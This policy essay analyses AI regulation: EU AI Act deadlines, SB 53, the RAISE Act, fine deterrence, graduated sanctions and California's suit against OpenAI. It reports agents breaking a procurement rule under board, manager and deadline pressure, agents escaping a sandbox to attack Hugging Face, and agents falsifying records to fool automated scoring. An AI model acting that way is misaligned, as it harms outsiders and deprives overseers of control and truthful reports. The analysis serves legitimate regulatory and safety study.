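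These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Some lighter duties have applied since August 2026. For example, deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition on them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

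Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the official reasons for the delay were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. It is fair to argue that this left companies unable to comply, because a deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, and providers were still waiting for the standards that would set out how to meet their own duties. Enforcing the law on time could have penalised small companies for gaps they couldn't fill.

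Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU's delay buys time without fixing this. Job applicants could instead object that they must wait another 16 months for protection. Some may wait longer, because the Act will cover a system already in use on the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid these duties until the tool is significantly redesigned, which also discourages improvements.

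The case for delay is strongest for duties that depend on the missing standards. A deployer can keep logs and tell workers about a system without those standards, so the EU could have kept the original date for these two duties. It did at least set fixed new dates instead of waiting for the standards, so nobody can extend the delay by holding them up.

### When an AI agent has to follow the rule

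A deployer may give an AI agent work that is subject to a legal rule and expect the agent to comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this expectation with twelve models, ten of which have publicly available weights. Each model played a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system and had to recommend one of five toner cartridge vendors. An environmental regulation favoured vendors with ISO 14001 certification. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the other three charged between $2,800 and $3,100, delivered sooner and offered better quality. The assistant was also instructed to watch costs.

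The researchers worded the regulation as a command, as a neutral statement that it existed, or as optional. They also varied what the agent learned about enforcement, from nothing to a likely audit with a $7,200 fine, and ran each combination 25 times. Across these combinations, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent.

Ten models always complied when the rule was a command and the instructions mentioned no fine. Several models, including these five, became less compliant when the instructions mentioned the smallest fine, $2,400, and described an audit as "unlikely but possible".

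| Compliance (percent) | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

The researchers put the chance of a fine at about 20 percent, so the expected fine was $480, while choosing the cheapest vendor saved $2,400. A party that cares only about money would break the rule, as the deterrence condition predicts. But such a party would also break a rule with no stated penalty, and most models didn't. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the fine led models to treat breaking the rule as something they could pay for rather than as forbidden. Gemini's compliance with the command returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and likely.

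Five of the twelve models, however, obeyed the command every time despite the small fine. The experiment also told the agents the size of the fine and that an audit was unlikely at the same time, so the low chance of an audit may have mattered more than the fine itself.

Pressure from the organisation had larger effects. The researchers tested most of it with the neutral wording:

- **Manager.** When a manager had authorised the agent to choose any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level.
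- **Board.** When the board had ordered cost savings, five models complied at most 4 percent of the time, however large the fine.
- **Deadline.** When an employee said the purchase was urgent and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. An added instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100 percent. The others reached between 0 and 45 percent.

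News that another company had been fined worked in the opposite direction, raising Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent.

These results probably overstate how often agents would break a clear legal duty. The neutral wording did not state that certification was compulsory, so some of the "violations" may reflect reasonable readings of an unclear rule. The study simulated one kind of purchase under one regulation. A result from 25 runs can easily be off by ten percentage points. The study didn't include the leading closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents give in to deadline pressure more readily than employees do.

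Even so, a deployer can't count an instruction to its agent as compliance. If a board asks for savings, the agent may commit violations that nobody ordered, and the company will probably still be liable. In October 2026 New York City's enforcement department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming technology they relied on. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that under Connecticut's new law, using an automated hiring tool is likewise no defence to a discrimination claim.

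The deployer should test its chosen model under realistic pressure, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply. It should word the rule as a command and leave out the size of the fine. Okamoto and colleagues also recommend sending urgent requests to a person and checking every transaction.

Those checks should cover what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave. In the experiment, the reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of violations. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases and breaks the rule in 100, a reviewer who searches its reasoning for the regulation would miss about four violations. Purchasing software that accepts only certified vendors would stop all 100, regardless of pressure from a manager or a deadline. This works when a computer can verify compliance, as with a certificate, but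 not when the rule requires judgment, as with a rule to treat applicants fairly.

### Duties for deployers or safeguards from the developer

A safeguard that the developer builds into the model covers every customer, and an inspector has to check only one company. This matters most when a single misuse could be catastrophic. The chance that every customer complies shrinks quickly as the number of customers grows, so a framework for preventing biological attacks shouldn't rely on customers' promises.

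Deployers are better placed than the developer to prevent harm that depends on the setting, because they know much more about how the model is used. The developer can't see whether an employer gives an applicant's score more weight than the interview, or whether a company consented to an attack on its network that a customer calls a test. If the model refused every doubtful request, it would block a lot of legitimate work.

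Local Law 144 puts almost all the duties on the employer, although employers and their auditors usually can't examine the vendor's model or training data. A framework designer can instead divide the duties by who has the information. The developer or vendor would supply test results, instructions and warnings about known faults, and the deployer would control who uses the tool, what they use it for and how that use is reviewed. A deployer that uses the tool without the vendor's test results shouldn't be able to blame the vendor later for failing to supply them.

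The White House has proposed shifting responsibility towards deployers. Its non-binding policy framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). A developer can't prevent every crime a customer commits, and unlimited liability might stop it from offering general-purpose models at all. But the proposal would leave states to pursue deployers, which are the hardest companies to observe, and would weaken developers' incentive to prevent misuse. The proposal is least convincing when the developer runs the model on its own servers and could have stopped the misuse.

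### Hosted models and public weights

A customer of a hosted model sends requests to the provider's servers and never holds the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it elsewhere.

| What the provider wants to do | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detect misuse | Monitor requests, if the contract allows it | Rely on reports from others |
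| Keep safeguards in place | Run filters on its own servers | Nothing prevents users from removing them |
| Correct a fault | Replace the model for every customer | Publish a new version, while old copies remain |
| Enforce its terms | Restrict or close the account | Sue for breach of the licence, if it can find the user |
| End access | Revoke the customer's key | Stop offering downloads, which doesn't affect existing copies |

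Even a provider that hosts the model can't take back what the model has already produced, such as working attack code. The provider may also be slow to cut off a customer that pays well. If the customer is a vendor with hundreds of clients of its own, closing its account would cut them all off for one client's misuse. To limit this, the provider can require the vendor to give each client a separate identifier, so that the provider can block only the offender. The contract should also name the violations that lead to suspension and the person who decides, or the provider may always find a reason not to suspend a customer that pays well.

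Okamoto and colleagues observe that companies building internal assistants often choose models with public weights because they are cheaper, easier to adapt and let the companies keep their data private. Such a deployer isn't necessarily less careful. Qwen, one of the models with public weights, resisted deadline pressure best once it had the extra instruction. A company that runs its own copy can also test one version and keep it, whereas a provider that hosts the model might replace it with one that behaves differently.

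For dangerous capabilities, though, the developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before it publishes the weights. The framework's designer should require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed and after further training by a skilled attacker, and to assume that some users will ignore the licence. If the risk is acceptable only when every deployer follows the usage policy, the developer should keep the model on its own servers.

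## Responding to breaches with penalties, courts and graduated sanctions

If nobody responds when a check finds a breach, the commitment will bind only the parties that wanted to keep it anyway. In the late 1980s, for example, a few years after the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and related matters that every member had to adopt. The programme had no explicit penalty for members that ignored the codes.

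Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in a study published in 2000. They used the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and change nothing.

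Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership slowed anyone down. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and found that plants owned by members emitted about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the owner's equipment and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI developer may need little outside pressure to protect its model weights from theft, but a lot to prevent harm to outsiders.

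Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that explicit sanctions, such as expulsion, could keep a programme from attracting the worst performers. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that sanctions affect who joins as well as how members behave.

### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, penalizes companies for breaking commitments of a kind they used to make voluntarily. It sets out five kinds of duty. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

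| Duty | What the developer must do | Room it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish a framework on ten topics and review it every year | The developer describes its own approach and sets its own thresholds |
| Adherence | Implement the framework and comply with it | The developer can change the text, and has 30 days to publish the change with a justification |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance | Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable |
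| Incident reports | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Offer an anonymous internal channel and don't retaliate against protected reports | Only certain employees and certain recipients qualify |

The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can later use these records to compare what the developer knew with what it published.

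The whistleblower rules protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. They do not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. An employee who uses the internal channel is entitled to a monthly update on the investigation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A breach of the publication, adherence, honesty or incident-reporting rules can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The attorney general enforces these penalties. The bill originally allowed $10 million. A California State Assembly analysis lists that reduction alongside the exemption for good-faith statements and a narrower definition of some critical incidents, which must now result in harm.

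The narrower definition mattered after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute leaves room to argue otherwise. A fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm occurs. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

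California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. METR did find that agents falsified parts of some records, but thought they were mainly trying to fool the automated scoring. The state would also have to link the behaviour to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A better trigger would be any unauthorised access by a model to an outsider's computer, whatever the damage, because a company can establish such access within hours.

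### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has a body that can write rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives this power to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office is part of the Department of Financial Services and will share enforcement with the attorney general. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

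The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. The European Commission can fine developers for breaching the Act whether or not they signed the Code, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply.

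| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
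| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident |

New York also reduced the RAISE Act's maximum fines before they applied to anyone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both limits by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

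### Whether the fines deter

The deterrence condition requires the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment to be at least as large as the gain. Suppose a developer gains $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests its framework requires. The table shows the lowest chance of punishment that would deter the developer, first if it pays the penalty but keeps the gain, and then if a court also takes the gain away.

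| Maximum fine | Fine alone | Fine and loss of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | Not even certainty | 99.5% |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, repeat violation) | Not even certainty | 98.5% |
| $10 million (SB 53 as first proposed) | Not even certainty | 95% |
| $30 million (EU, turnover of $1 billion) | Not even certainty | 87% |
| $1.2 billion (EU, turnover of $40 billion) | 17% | 14% |

The American fines can deter only breaches that gain a developer little. If a violation has a 25 percent chance of bringing a $1 million fine, the fine deters a developer that would gain up to $250,000. That may be enough to get a report published on time, but it won't persuade anyone to hold back a valuable model, and neither would the original $10 million fine.

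If each skipped test counts as a separate violation, a developer that skips 20 could owe $20 million under SB 53. For expected fines to match a gain of $200 million, it would take 200 violations if punishment were certain, or 800 if the chance of punishment were 25 percent. A legislature can avoid disputes over the count by fining the developer for each day the breach continues, or by setting the fine as a multiple of the gain. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the multiple has to be at least four.

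The European fine depends on turnover, so it is a weak deterrent for a young company with little revenue and a high valuation. A developer needs a turnover of about $6.7 billion before 3 percent of it equals $200 million. The figures are also maximums, and if the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer with $40 billion in turnover would pay $120 million and still profit from the breach.

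A developer that only has to return its profits when caught loses nothing by breaching a commitment, so it must also face a further penalty. The profits from a breach are also hard to measure. If a developer releases a model two months early and the model earns $500 million in a year, a court has to decide how much of that income came from the early release and how much from customers who would have signed up anyway.

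An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can limit how much a developer gains from a breach. Suppose the breach brings in $20 million a month for ten months, and the fine is $200 million. Without an injunction, the fine deters the developer only if punishment is certain. If a court stops the breach after two months whenever the state detects it, a developer that is caught gains only $40 million before paying the fine, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it falls to about 56 percent. The order must come early, because one issued in the tenth month would be too late to reduce the gain.

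### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the claim under that law.

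The two claims cover different conduct. In the unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading because it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its controls were insufficient. The nuisance claim does not require a broken promise. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A company can't defeat that argument by having promised little, so nuisance law is useful when a company's framework is weak. However, it gives companies much less notice of what they have to do.

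The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

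OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. He also said that OpenAI had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoena. No court has tested the state's allegations or ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

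The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and injunctions. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, they would owe $5 billion.

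In California's suit against OpenAI, the injunction may matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A court can make such an order checkable, for example by requiring a monitor on every test in which a model uses tools and naming an outside expert to confirm compliance. An order to "test safely" would leave the parties disputing what those words mean.

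California had already negotiated with OpenAI. In October 2025, the state Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had obtained concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". A court could do little to enforce that phrase unless the underlying terms specified who had to do what.

Other authorities have used gentler methods so far. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. An investigation doesn't establish that any of them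 broke the law.

### When a duty rewards weak promises

Under SB 53 the developer writes most of the rules that bind it, so each extra promise is another way to break the law. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and for each one there is a 5 percent chance per year that the state finds an accidental breach. The developer can expect one fine a year, or one every four years if it cuts the framework to five promises.

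With a $1 million fine, the shorter framework saves $750,000 a year, which a large developer may not notice, but with a $1.2 billion fine it saves $900 million. Fines high enough to deter serious breaches therefore also give developers a strong reason to promise less. The low fines in SB 53 have the advantage of keeping this incentive small, although lawsuits and bad publicity can add to it.

SB 53 does little to stop a developer from weakening its own safety framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use, but the developer decides how demanding its approach will be. A developer could describe its approach to outside assessment as "we consult third parties when appropriate" and comply with little effort. It could also replace a strict rule with a loose one and publish the change 30 days later, after releasing the model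 in question.

A law can deal with this by setting the minimum that every framework must require on each topic, such as dangerous-capability tests before employees use a model, a monitor on every run with tools, and a pause after an unresolved alert. Amendments that weaken a framework would need advance notice and would not apply to models already under test.

Penalties can have two levels. The full fine would apply to breaches of the minimum. A developer that broke a stricter, voluntary promise would have to disclose and correct the failure, but would pay a fine only if it had concealed the failure or never intended to keep the promise. This removes most of the risk from promising more than the minimum. Honesty rules still have to cover the voluntary promises, or companies could advertise safeguards they don't have.

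Somebody has to write the minimum and keep it current. New York's new office could do so if its rulemaking powers extend that far. The EU's Code of Practice is already more specific than SB 53, but it is voluntary, and developers can try to show compliance by other means. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify developers, and that certification give a developer a defence in some injury lawsuits. Private bodies may attract more technical staff than a state office, but they would also compete for developers' business, which caused problems among the auditors in Gujarat. AB 1405, introduced the same year, addressed part of that problem with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

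According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to have outside auditors check whether they followed their own safety protocols, but only from 2030, so that enough auditors would exist by then. The final law only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Some people see the veto as a missed opportunity. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack. His claim is hard to test, since an auditor in 2025 might have checked only released models and missed the unmonitored tests.

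### Graduated sanctions

A regulator that can only send a letter or sue for a billion dollars will usually send the letter. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes a pyramid of sanctions to provide options in between. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and advice. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking a licence. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

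Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator that punishes from the start wastes money on companies willing to comply and makes them resentful, while one that only persuades gets exploited by companies that aren't willing. Starting with persuasion lets the regulator find out which kind of company it is dealing with. Persuasion works best when the company knows that severe sanctions are available, so a regulator that can credibly threaten them should rarely have to impose them.

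AI developers pose two difficulties for this approach. A first breach may cause irreversible harm, in which case the regulator can't spend six months on persuasion. A designer can solve this by requiring the developer to stop the dangerous activity at once, whoever was at fault, and letting the regulator decide on the sanction later. The second difficulty is that if a first breach brings only a warning, every developer can expect to keep the profit from one. The designer can prevent this by making even the lowest sanction take away what the developer gained.

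The ladder below uses illustrative deadlines.

| Level | When it applies | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A late report, an unclear clause or an honest mistake | Public notice, ten days to fix the problem and surrender of any gain | The regulator confirms the fix |
| Outside review | A missed correction, or a second breach within a year | A reviewer chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer | The reviewer finds no open breach |
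| Financial penalty | A deliberate or reckless breach, or concealment | Surrender of the gain, and a fine based on the gain and the chance of detection | Payment and a clean review |
| Restricted activity | A required safeguard is missing and the developer has not installed it | No training, testing or internal use that depends on the safeguard | An independent test shows that the safeguard works |
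| Restricted development | Repeated serious breaches, or false reports about them | No new models above a set capability, and withdrawal of the models concerned | A court or independent panel lifts the order |

The response to a serious breach can start at any level of the ladder. The dispute over misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would have started with correction. The regulator would have decided what the clause meant, told OpenAI to comply by a set date, and barred large-scale internal use until then. The response to a company that knowingly vouched for a monitor it had switched off would start with a fine. A developer that tried and failed to build a safeguard wouldn't be fined, but it still couldn't carry out the activity that needs the safeguard.

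The top-level sanction, stopping a whole company from working, is effective only if developers believe the state would use it. That may be doubtful in California. The L.A. Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A government that benefits this much will hesitate to shut down a developer. An order against one model or one kind of test costs the state less, so the threat is more believable. The law can also specify in advance which findings trigger the order, so that an official has to justify not issuing it.

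Sanctions for evaluators and deployers need fewer steps. An evaluator that makes an honest mistake can repeat the work under supervision, but one that softens a finding for a client should lose its place on the list of approved evaluators. A developer can warn a deployer, then restrict its account, and then close it. A deployer such as a bank or hospital may depend on the model, so the developer should give it enough notice to switch to another model unless the misuse is dangerous.

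### Leniency for self-reporting

The developer usually knows about a breach long before anyone else, so a regulator may want to offer a reduced penalty for confessing. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how to do this without losing deterrence. A party that has already broken the rule will confess if the reduced penalty is no more than the penalty it expects if it stays silent.

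If a developer gains $200 million by breaking a rule and faces a 25 percent chance of a $1.2 billion fine, staying silent costs it $300 million on average. It will confess if confessing costs less than that. But if confessing costs less than $200 million, the developer can break the rule, confess and still make a profit.

| Fine after a confession | Does the developer confess? | Does it profit from breaking the rule? |
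|---|---|---|
| $120 million (10%) | Yes | Yes, by $80 million |
| $240 million (20%) | Yes | No, it loses $40 million |
| $480 million (40%) | No | No, it loses $100 million on average by staying silent |

The reduced fine therefore has to be between $200 million and $300 million. No such range exists under SB 53's $1 million maximum, because the breach is profitable even without leniency. A regulator that doesn't know the gain in advance can require the developer to surrender it and pay a small fine. Staying silent then costs the developer $350 million on average, since detection would also take the gain away, so it will confess as long as the added fine is below $150 million. Breaching and then confessing is never profitable under this rule, provided that the regulator measures the gain correctly.

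Raising the fine for repeat offenders can discourage them from confessing. If the regulator raises the reduced fine to 50 percent of the full fine for a second confession, the developer would owe $600 million for confessing but expect to pay only $300 million for hiding the breach, so it would hide it. An outside review after the first confession is a better response because it makes hiding a later breach riskier. If the review raises the chance of detection to 60 percent, the expected fine for hiding a breach rises to $720 million, and the developer has a reason to confess again, even at the higher rate.

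Leniency should also depend on timing and completeness. A developer that reports a breach after the victim has discovered it gives the regulator little new information. To qualify, a developer would have to report within a few days of finding the breach, hand over the logs, warn anyone affected and stop the activity. It would lose the reduction if the logs later showed that it had left something out. If a developer and an evaluator concealed a finding together, the regulator can make each doubt that the other will keep quiet by offering the reduction only to whichever reports first, as competition authorities do with cartel members.

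Many incidents involve no breach, and a developer should be able to report those without penalty. In American aviation, NASA runs a reporting system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report through it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by exempting incident reports from public records requests. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state also publishes anonymised totals, so the public learns how often incidents occur but not which company had them.

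OpenAI's disclosure of more than 80 losses of control shows how hard it is to penalise breaches without discouraging disclosure. The attorney general put the number in the complaint, and other developers may conclude that they should count such cases less carefully or tell the state less. California could answer that OpenAI gave the total but withheld the details, and that a company shouldn't earn leniency with a number nobody can check. It would have helped both sides to have a written rule that specified which records a developer must hand over, ruled out penalties for incidents that it reported in full and that involved no breach, and kept the full fine for incidents it left out.
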